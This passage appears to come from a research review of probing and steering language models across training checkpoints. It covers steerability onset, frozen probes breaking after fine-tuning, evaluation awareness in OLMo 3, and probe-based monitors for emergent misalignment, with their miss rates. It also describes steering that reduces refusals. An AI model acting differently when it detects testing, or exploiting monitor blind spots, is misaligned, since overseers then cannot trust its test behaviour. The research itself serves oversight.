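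*Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) studied how a fully trained model represents its user's expertise. A probe decoded expertise best at layer 8, but editing the representation there had no effect on the output. The same edit began to affect the output near layer 36. The layer with the best probe score can therefore be a poor place to steer the model.

### Repair of binding errors

Ravulapalli and Chadha steered with a much stronger edit and found large effects early in training. For each prompt in the binding task that the model answered wrongly, they took the probe's direction from the model's wrong action word towards a target word, and added

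$$h' = h + 0.5\,\lVert h\rVert\,\hat u$$

where $\hat u$ is that direction scaled to length 1. The push is thus half as long as the hidden state itself. In one version the target was the true answer, and in another it was the word that the probe decoded. The control was a random direction of the same length. An error counts as repaired if the model then gives the right word.

| Pythia size | Step | Errors | Repaired, true answer as target | Repaired, probe's answer as target | Repaired, random direction |
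|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 1,000 | 324 | 9 (3%) | 3 (1%) | 5 (2%) |
| 1.4 billion | 8,000 | 298 | 239 (80%) | 56 (19%) | 12 (4%) |
| 1.4 billion | 143,000 | 271 | 241 (89%) | 174 (64%) | 21 (8%) |
| 6.9 billion | 1,000 | 221 | 29 (13%) | 18 (8%) | 5 (2%) |
| 6.9 billion | 8,000 | 214 | 98 (46%) | 35 (16%) | 7 (3%) |
| 6.9 billion | 143,000 | 182 | 159 (87%) | 100 (55%) | 15 (8%) |

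In the smaller model, steering towards the true answer already repaired 80 per cent of errors at step 8,000, less than 6 per cent of the way through training. The output was already responding to these directions, which counts against a general rule that decodable directions gain causal effect only late. Steering towards the probe's answer repaired 19 per cent of errors at step 8,000 and 64 per cent at the end of training, so this measure alone would make the model seem to become steerable late.

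When the probe is right, both versions make the same edit and get the same result, so the gap between them comes entirely from prompts on which the probe chose the wrong word. At step 8,000, steering towards the true answer repaired 183 more errors than steering towards the probe's answer, so the probe was wrong on at least 183 of the 298.

The earlier counts of what the probe got right suggest how much this matters. In those files, the probe was right on 23 per cent of the model's errors at step 8,000 and on 83 per cent at the end. If the edit works equally well whether or not the probe is right, the expected repair rates are

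$$0.23 \times 0.80 \approx 18\%, \qquad 0.83 \times 0.89 \approx 74\%$$

The observed rates were 19 and 64 per cent. This is only a rough check, because the counts come from different saved files and the layer varies between checkpoints. It suggests that repairs increased after step 8,000 mainly because the probe chose better targets. Ravulapalli and Chadha point out that they can't separate this from a change in how strongly the output responds using their saved totals, because they didn't record the probe's target for each prompt.

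In the smaller model, steering still starts to work between steps 1,000 and 8,000. At step 1,000, even steering toward the true answer repaired hardly more errors than steering in a random direction. In the larger model, the share of errors repaired by steering toward the true answer rises more evenly, from 13 to 46 to 87 per cent, so that model's response to steering probably kept improving for longer.

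Steering towards the probe's answer can also spoil answers that were already right, which a count of repairs leaves out. At step 8,000, steering lowered the smaller model's accuracy on all 400 prompts from 25.5 to 23.8 per cent. It repaired 56 errors, so it must also have spoiled about 63 of the 102 right answers. At the end of training, steering raised accuracy from 32.3 to 75.3 per cent and, by the same arithmetic, spoiled only about two right answers. For the larger model, it spoiled about 38 of 54 right answers at step 8,000 and 26 of 86 at the end.

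A repair doesn't show that the model normally uses this direction to match names with words. The probe's labels are the action words, so pushing towards "clean" might simply make "clean" more likely in any prompt. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* reports an effect of this kind. When the experimenters changed which output word stood for which answer, the unedited models followed the new rule, but the effect of steering did not reverse.

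### The onset of steerability in Crystal

The clearest evidence for a late onset comes from She, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*. They studied checkpoints, spaced 15,000 steps apart, of the 7-billion-parameter Crystal model, another LLM360 project. They first fine-tuned each checkpoint briefly on conversations because the raw checkpoints didn't give meaningful replies.

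For each of six emotions, the team used 256 pairs of short scenarios, one evoking the emotion and one evoking another. They took the difference between the two scenarios' hidden states at the last token and found the direction along which these differences varied most (the first principal component). They multiplied this direction by 40, added it to the top ten layers, and asked ChatGPT to rate the emotion in the model's reply. A steered reply from the fully fine-tuned model served as the reference for a score of 10.

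Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68 per cent of the way through training, when the effect rose sharply. Fear also became steerable relatively early. Sadness, surprise and disgust came later, and steering towards them still gave inconclusive results at the end of training. Prompting could make the model express anger earlier in training than steering could.

The team also steered the model towards correct answers on four multiple-choice tests. They built the directions from questions paired with right and wrong answers, and considered the model steerable from the point in training where steering raised its accuracy above the unedited level. Before that, steering made the model less accurate.

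| Test | Steering helps from | Largest jump in separability score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA, elementary science facts | 65% of training | 63% |
| RACE, reading comprehension | 90% | 93% |
| ARC Easy, school science | 98% | 100% |
| ARC Challenge, harder school science | 99% | 99% |

The separability score is the inner product between the direction and the hidden states of new examples. The last column shows when this score differed most between neighbouring layers. The two columns agree closely, but three of the four tests fall near the end of training, so the correlation depends mostly on OpenBookQA. On RACE and ARC Easy, this largest difference came after steering had begun to help, so it gave no advance warning. For anger, the scores looked like noise before 48 per cent of training and exceeded 0.8 in the higher layers after 68 per cent.

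She and colleagues attribute the late onset to concepts becoming linearly separable late, which would make directions from early checkpoints mostly noise. If so, the dates show when their method began to find a good direction, and a better method might have worked at earlier checkpoints. Similarly, in the binding result, a poor choice of target made the model look less steerable than it was. They also kept the steering strength fixed, though the size of the hidden states may have changed across checkpoints, and they note that the best strength differed between models.

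Studies of finished models support a link between separability and steering. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering worked better when the two groups of hidden states were further apart and the differences within pairs pointed the same way. Even then, it often had the opposite of the intended effect on individual prompts. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar correlation across model families. These studies measure quantities such as the distance between groups relative to their spread, which can keep growing after probe accuracy reaches its ceiling. Xun's probes had near-perfect scores while steering did nothing, so a high AUROC does not guarantee that steering will work.

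Concepts of this kind don't always become steerable late. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) followed directions for personality traits through 17 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. Steering each checkpoint with its own directions worked from early in pretraining and stayed stable afterwards. This makes a general late onset of steerability unlikely, but it doesn't refute the date for anger in Crystal, because the study used a different model and a different way of finding directions.

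### Steering later models with earlier directions

A direction from one checkpoint can also steer a later model. This tests whether the later model responds to the direction, not whether the earlier checkpoint would have. A direction might form early, stay in place, and affect the output only once later layers have learned to use it.

Qian and colleagues took directions from the checkpoint halfway through Amber's pretraining and added them to AmberChat, the conversational model made from the finished Amber. Each direction was the difference between the average hidden states of positive and negative examples. The halfway directions were about as useful as directions from AmberChat itself. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether answers repeat common falsehoods, the halfway direction raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative from 0.373 to 0.684, and AmberChat's own direction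 raised it to 0.662. On a test of stereotypes, the halfway direction raised the score from 0.538 to 0.580, and AmberChat's own raised it to 0.583.

Steering towards truthfulness also made other results worse. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 0.366 to 0.336, and the stereotype score fell from 0.538 to 0.500. The team searched for a good layer and steering strength, which makes success more likely than with a fixed edit like Xun's. Their main comparisons were with AmberChat's own directions and with fine-tuning, so they don't show how much a random steering vector of the same size would have changed the results.

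They also took directions from checkpoints at various points in pretraining and found a fairly strong correlation between a checkpoint's probe accuracy and how well its direction steered AmberChat. This fits the idea that a more separable concept gives a better steering direction. But all the directions were tested on AmberChat, a later model, so the result can't show when Amber itself became steerable.

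Maruyama and Pace ran a similar test on OLMo 3, using the directions for harmful requests described earlier. They took directions from six checkpoints, multiplied each by factors between −2 and 2, and added the results to the final chat model. A language model then judged whether the replies were refusals or incoherent. Without steering, the chat model refused about 32 per cent of a mixed set of harmful and harmless questions.

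Directions from the earliest checkpoints were so long that they broke the output. Their length was not the only problem, because they still did not control refusals reliably after being rescaled to suit the hidden states. From about step 100,000, roughly 7 per cent of the way through the first stage of training, small pushes along the direction changed the refusal rate predictably without much incoherence. This timing is approximate because there were only six checkpoints. Directions from after pretraining worked much better than these.

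Pushing towards harmfulness could make the model refuse nearly everything, but pushing away from it reduced refusals only modestly. Maruyama and Pace warn that refusal is only a proxy, because a model can represent the harmfulness of a request separately from its decision to refuse. A direction might therefore represent harm well and still have little effect on refusals.

### Task, direction and strength

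The studies that steer each checkpoint with its own direction differ in almost every part of the procedure:

| Study | Direction | Edit | When steering starts to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xun, Pythia | Probe weights for one variable | Fixed length, one site | No lasting effect by the end |
| Ravulapalli and Chadha, Pythia-1.4B, true answer as target | Probe weights, from one answer word to another | Half the hidden state's length, one layer | Between 1% and 6% of training |
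| She and colleagues, Crystal | First principal component of paired differences | Fixed multiple, top ten layers | 65% to 99% on the four tests |
| *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, OLMo 3 | Trait vectors | Fixed multiple, one layer | Early in pretraining |

Even within a single study, the point in training when a direction begins to affect output varies by task. She and colleagues used the same model and procedure for four multiple-choice tests, and found dates ranging from 65 to 99 per cent of training. Some of this variation may reflect differences in how well the procedure found a direction for each test.

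Differences in intervention strength probably explain part of the contrast between the two Pythia studies. A hidden state in Pythia-1.4B has 2,048 numbers. If their root-mean-square value is 1, the state has a length of about 45, and the edit used to repair binding errors has a length of about 23. Xun's largest reported effect was 0.016, for a push of length 1. If that effect grew in proportion, a push of length 23 would change the answer score by only 0.37, while the median gap between the wrong word and the right one on late binding errors was 1.6. The response to large pushes may not be proportional, but on these figures a stronger push alone would not repair most errors.

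The choice of direction therefore probably matters too. Steering from one answer word towards another can favour the target word directly, whereas the variable in Xun's tasks may affect the answer only through further computation. If so, steering along a word's direction will usually work earlier than steering along a more abstract concept's direction, even if probes decode both equally well.

An experiment could separate these explanations by steering the same prompts at every checkpoint, including those before step 1,000, with three kinds of direction: probe weights, differences between average hidden states, and directions learned from their effect on output. It would test every layer and a range of strengths, each set as a fraction of the hidden state's length. If only the probe weights failed at early checkpoints, the choice of direction would explain the lag. If every direction failed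 at every layer and at every strength that kept the output coherent, there would be much stronger evidence that the model had encoded the concept before its output could respond to it.

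## Probing through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers usually train a language model further after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the model learns from example answers, and in direct preference optimisation (DPO) it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning the model generates its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. When a program checks the answers, as in arithmetic or coding, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

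Most concepts that researchers probe for are already decodable before fine-tuning begins. The open questions are whether further training makes a concept easier to decode, changes its direction or leaves it unchanged, and whether behaviour can change while its representation stays the same. Around 2020, researchers compared probes on BERT before and after fine-tuning, mostly without probing the checkpoints in between. Some developers now publish those intermediate checkpoints too.

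A concept that is already decodable can become easier to decode with further training. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports the error of probes for truth on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. With a million labelled examples, the error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of the first pretraining stage and 0.111 in the released base model. Post-training lowered the error further, regardless of how many labelled examples the probe had.

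### Arithmetic errors during reinforcement learning

A popular explanation for the gains from RLVR is that the model could already solve the problems, and training only makes its good solutions more likely. If so, the model's output should change more than its hidden states. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) tested this on 13 checkpoints, 200 steps apart, from the RLVR stage of the billion-parameter OLMo 2 model.

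The model's first-try accuracy on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren, rose from 0.580 to 0.613. The share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 0.945 to 0.969.

The researchers took the model's correct solutions and planted an error in an early step. They added 3 to a number, swapped an operator or changed the scale of a result, then let the model continue. At each checkpoint, they fitted a new probe to tell the original solutions from the altered ones, using the hidden state at a number in a later step that depended on the altered step. For the added 3, the AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 across checkpoints. That range of 0.042 is about the uncertainty of a single score (±0.044). The ranges for the other two errors were 0.032 and 0.033.

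A flat curve could also mean that the method can't detect change, so Bangera and Gupta ran a positive control. They used the same procedure on unaltered solutions to predict whether a hidden state came from an early or a late checkpoint. The AUROC reached 0.93 at the final answer token but was close to chance at the reasoning steps. RLVR had therefore changed the hidden states at the answer token, but hardly at all during the reasoning.

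This control shows that the procedure can detect some changes, but not necessarily a change in how the model encodes errors. If training had added the same vector to every hidden state, a probe could easily identify the checkpoint, but the errors would be as decodable as before. The result at the answer token is more informative because the hidden states there had clearly changed, yet the AUROC for planted errors varied by only 0.021 across the five checkpoints tested.

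Some of the flatness may be a ceiling effect. When Bangera and Gupta repeated the test at every layer with about 20 per cent more examples, the AUROC at layer 6 averaged 0.983, which leaves little room for improvement. At layer 11, which the main test used, it averaged 0.933, about 0.10 higher than in that test. The original scores therefore depended heavily on how much data the probe had.

It is also unclear how much the probe's success depends on reasoning. Bangera and Gupta conclude from the chance-level AUROC before the first layer that the model computes the error signal in its middle layers. But a starting vector contains only the identity of the current token. The AUROC was already 0.868 after one layer and 0.952 after two, so the model may simply be bringing in the altered number from earlier in the text. A classifier given only the text would show how much of the score this explains.

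The curve for the rescaled results may not be flat either. A straight line explains 34.5 per cent of its variation between checkpoints. With 13 independent points, a fit this good would happen by chance only about 3.5 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence of a trend, since there were three curves to test, but it doesn't support the paper's claim that the drift is indistinguishable from zero.

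The main limitation is the small gain in behaviour. First-try accuracy rose by 3.3 points on at most 200 problems, and with 256 attempts the model solved 124 of 128 problems instead of 121. If error decodability had improved by a similar 0.033, the change would have been within the uncertainty of the AUROC. The series also starts at step 200, so it misses any change at the beginning of RLVR. The experiment shows that one small model can improve slightly without a large change in how decodable these errors are, but not whether the much larger gains of other reasoning models also leave their hidden states unchanged.

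### How post-training makes frozen probes fail

Ravulapalli and Chadha found a much larger change when they tested four stages of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on their binding task, in which a model has to recall which item goes with which name. The base model made 194 errors on 400 prompts. The number of errors fell to 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO, and 48 after reinforcement learning. The probe's accuracy also rose during SFT, from 0.787 to 0.953, and then levelled off. With only one checkpoint per stage, there is no way to tell whether the hidden states or the output improved first.

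They also probed an OLMo 3 model of the same size during 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on coding problems. The model's accuracy on binding prompts with ten pairs fell from 0.590 to 0.510. The accuracy of a probe fitted to the base model and then frozen fell from 0.864 to 0.714. Refitting the probe at each checkpoint avoided about half of that loss, leaving its accuracy at 0.792.

It is less certain that the binding itself became harder to decode. Ravulapalli and Chadha report a significant fall for the refitted probe in this analysis, but no trend for a refitted probe in another analysis of the same run. The two analyses probably used different checkpoints, because the other had five and the frozen probe's exact p-value in this one, 0.0004, requires at least seven. The raw data for these results isn't public, so nobody else can resolve the discrepancy yet.

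A frozen probe can fail not only when a concept moves to a new direction but also when fine-tuning mixes something unrelated into the old one, even if no information is lost. In a small example, let $c$ be the concept and $n$ an unrelated property, each +1 or −1 at random, and let the hidden state be $h = (c, n)$. A probe that uses only the first number is always right. Now suppose that fine-tuning mixes the unrelated property into that number:

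$$h' = Mh, \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad h' = (c + 2n,\ n)$$

The first number now always has the sign of $n$, so the frozen probe is right only half of the time. A refitted probe can subtract twice the second number from the first and recover $c$ perfectly. More generally, if $M$ has an inverse, every old probe $w$ has an exact replacement:

$$w' = (M^{-1})^\top w, \qquad w'^\top h' = w^\top M^{-1} M h = w^\top h$$

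In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested how well this describes real updates. He fitted probes to two chat models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, then applied the frozen probes to updated versions of the same models. Most of the fine-tuning used LoRA, which saves compute by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. The AUROC dropped by at least 0.05 in 43 per cent of the LoRA cases, compared with 1.9 per cent of the cases where Duan only stored the weights with less precision.

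Probes retrained on the updated models recovered a median of 98 per cent of the lost AUROC in the 42 cases he checked. He also repaired the frozen probes without new labels. He ran the same prompts through the old and new models, estimated a map from the new hidden states back to the old ones, and applied the frozen probe to the mapped states. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, although he counted a repair as successful if it recovered as little as half of the loss or brought the AUROC above 0.70. Maps fitted to mismatched prompts made the probes worse. Evidently, the hidden states had changed in a largely reversible way, much as in the small example.

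Across all types of update, 57 per cent of the probes for personal information had a large drop, compared with 36 per cent of those for harmful requests and 8 per cent of those that separated unsafe requests from safe ones that sound unsafe. The last group of probes stayed fairly stable even after fine-tuning on refusals, so training a behaviour doesn't necessarily break the probe related to it. These probes also started with a median AUROC of 0.993, against 0.848 for personal information. This may explain part of the difference, because examples far from a probe's decision boundary can move further before they cross it.

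Duan compared models only before and after each update, so his results don't show when a frozen probe starts to fail. But anyone monitoring a model with a probe would be wise to retest it after any fine-tuning.

### Fine-tuning on three kinds of text

Reblitz-Richardson looked for changes that even a refitted probe's accuracy might miss. Starting from the step-1,000 checkpoint of the billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, he fine-tuned one copy on fables and fairy tales, one on short moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on neutral text by Darwin. He used LoRA for 1,000 steps each time and then ran his probe for morally loaded words:

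| Result after fine-tuning | Stories | Statements | Neutral text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy at the best layer | 0.740 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Critical noise, average over layers | 7.38 | 5.63 | 6.94 |
| Layers with reduced critical noise, out of 16 | 6 | 10 | 7 |

Accuracy was almost identical (0.740 and 0.750), but the copy trained on statements tolerated less noise before its probes failed. Accuracy wasn't at its ceiling here, so a difference could have appeared, but the test set had only about 96 sentences, and the gap amounts to one of them. With a standard error of about 0.044, the test could easily have missed a real difference of several points.

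The critical noise in the table also depends on the size of the hidden states, which were about 10 per cent smaller after training on statements. Reblitz-Richardson therefore repeated the fine-tuning, calculated critical noise directly from the examples' distances to the boundary, and rescaled the hidden states. Rescaling reduced the difference between stories and statements from 1.34 (95 per cent interval 0.24 to 2.47) to 0.44 (0.01 to 0.91).

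Scale accounted for about two-thirds of the difference, and the remainder is barely distinguishable from zero. The interval also doesn't show how much the result would vary if he fine-tuned the models again with different random seeds. Critical noise may have revealed something that accuracy missed, but this experiment is much weaker evidence of that than the original values suggested.

The cause may be the repetitiveness of the statements more than their moral content. They follow a few fixed templates, and the model's loss on them fell from 5.5 to 1.0, while its loss on the stories fell only from 4.3 to 4.0. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that memorising the templates made the model's encoding of moral words more fragile. Fine-tuning on equally repetitive statements about a neutral subject would test whether the moral content matters.

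### Evaluation awareness in OLMo 3

If a model can tell that it is being tested, its behaviour in the test may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) followed the distinction between testing and real use through the base, SFT, DPO and final reasoning versions of two OLMo 3 models. They took 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study. In each pair, one prompt tells the model that it is talking to a real user and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. For each version, they calculated a direction from the average difference between the hidden states for the two kinds of prompt, then tested whether it separated real conversations from benchmark questions.

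The direction already separated them to some extent in the base models. The separation improved after SFT and changed little afterwards. The direction turned by about 44 degrees between the base and post-trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, and by about 34 degrees for the 32-billion-parameter model. It turned by less than 4 degrees between any two post-trained versions. Heidari and colleagues used the same 16 pairs every time, so these angles reflect changes in the model, not different examples.

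It is less certain what the direction detects, because the benchmark questions differ from the conversations in topic, style and length, and any of these could help separate them. Heidari and colleagues think such features are unlikely to dominate the direction, since the 16 pairs differ only in wording about evaluation. But a direction found with well-matched pairs can still separate poorly matched test prompts for reasons unrelated to evaluation. At several layers of the OLMo models, the AUROC was below chance.

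They also asked GPT-5.4 to judge whether the models' answers showed any sign of awareness of being tested. The table gives the share of answers with at least a weak sign:

| Version | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| After SFT | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| After DPO | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Final reasoning model | 3.2% | 6.1% |

In the larger model, the rate rose by more than half between DPO and the final version, although the direction hardly changed. The probe's scores also failed to predict which prompts would draw such remarks. The rank correlation between the probe's scores and the judge's stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and for most models random directions did about as well.

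The effect of steering along this direction also changed with training. In the smaller model the largest effect grew at each stage, but in the larger one it was strongest in the base model, weaker after SFT and stronger again in the final version. The paper's abstract describes only the first pattern.

Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, tracked mentions of a possible test in the 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning at more checkpoints, without a probe. They used 444 harmful requests and had a language model check the reasoning before each answer. Such mentions appeared in about 1.2 per cent of the reasoning texts at the end of pretraining, were common during SFT, fell sharply after DPO, and then increased by about half over ten checkpoints of reinforcement learning.

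The model may have learned how often to mention a possible test by imitating its training data, which would explain the changes at SFT and DPO. On 6,735 safety prompts that both stages share, 21 per cent of the example answers for SFT mentioned a possible test, compared with 8 per cent of the preferred answers for DPO. Imitation can't explain the rise during reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own answers, which Ai2 hasn't released.

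Together, the two studies suggest that how often a model remarks on being tested can change a lot while the direction for evaluation stays almost fixed. However, they used different prompts and judges, and Bharadwaj and Kirk's reinforcement-learning checkpoints come from OLMo 3.1, a version with a longer run. Fitting the probe at those ten checkpoints, on the same 444 requests, would test this more directly.

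### Dating emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. It tends to appear late in fine-tuning. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) checked models every 5 steps during 40 steps of training on insecure code. In the runs that became misaligned, an average of 93 per cent of the improvement at writing such code came before the misalignment appeared. A probe might therefore have time to warn of misalignment before it appears.

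Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tested such a warning system on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, they found seven directions in each model, for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, and froze them. Every 10 steps they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far the average hidden state had moved along each direction:

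$$\Delta s_t^{(k)} = \left(\bar h^{(k)} - \bar h^{(0)}\right) \cdot d_t$$

Here $d_t$ is the direction for trait $t$, and $\bar h^{(k)}$ is the average hidden state at checkpoint $k$. A regression fitted on earlier fine-tuning runs then used these seven numbers to predict what share of the model's answers would be misaligned. The team called a checkpoint dangerous if GPT-4o judged more than 6 per cent of the answers to be misaligned.

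On 468 checkpoints from three new datasets, the best version of the monitor missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints and raised 5 false alarms on the other 251. But it gave hardly any advance warning. In the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the run crossed the behavioural threshold in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in 4. The average lead was 0.4 steps.

This result was likely because Nghiem and colleagues trained the regression to predict misalignment at the current checkpoint, so a perfect regression would raise every alarm exactly when behaviour crossed the threshold. Testing for an earlier signal would require training the regression to predict misalignment 10 or 20 steps ahead. All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous, which hints that this might work.

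A control experiment shows that the monitor responds to more than how far fine-tuning moves the hidden states. The team fine-tuned each model on the same questions about extreme sports, once with dangerous answers and once with harmless ones. Between 7.4 and 26.4 per cent of replies to the standard test questions were misaligned after dangerous fine-tuning, compared with less than 0.5 per cent after harmless fine-tuning. In the LLaMA model, harmless fine-tuning moved the hidden states 72 per cent as far as dangerous fine-tuning did, but the monitor predicted only 21 per cent as much misalignment. Across all four models, the monitor missed 6.2 per cent of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 0.9 per cent of the safe ones.

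The monitor worked less well outside the conditions the team had calibrated it for. When they fine-tuned all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, it missed about 22 per cent of the dangerous checkpoints. The same type of regression missed every dangerous checkpoint on a previously unseen 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and recalibration reduced the miss rate to 16.4 per cent. The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began, probably because it measures movement from the starting point and these models had less distance to move.
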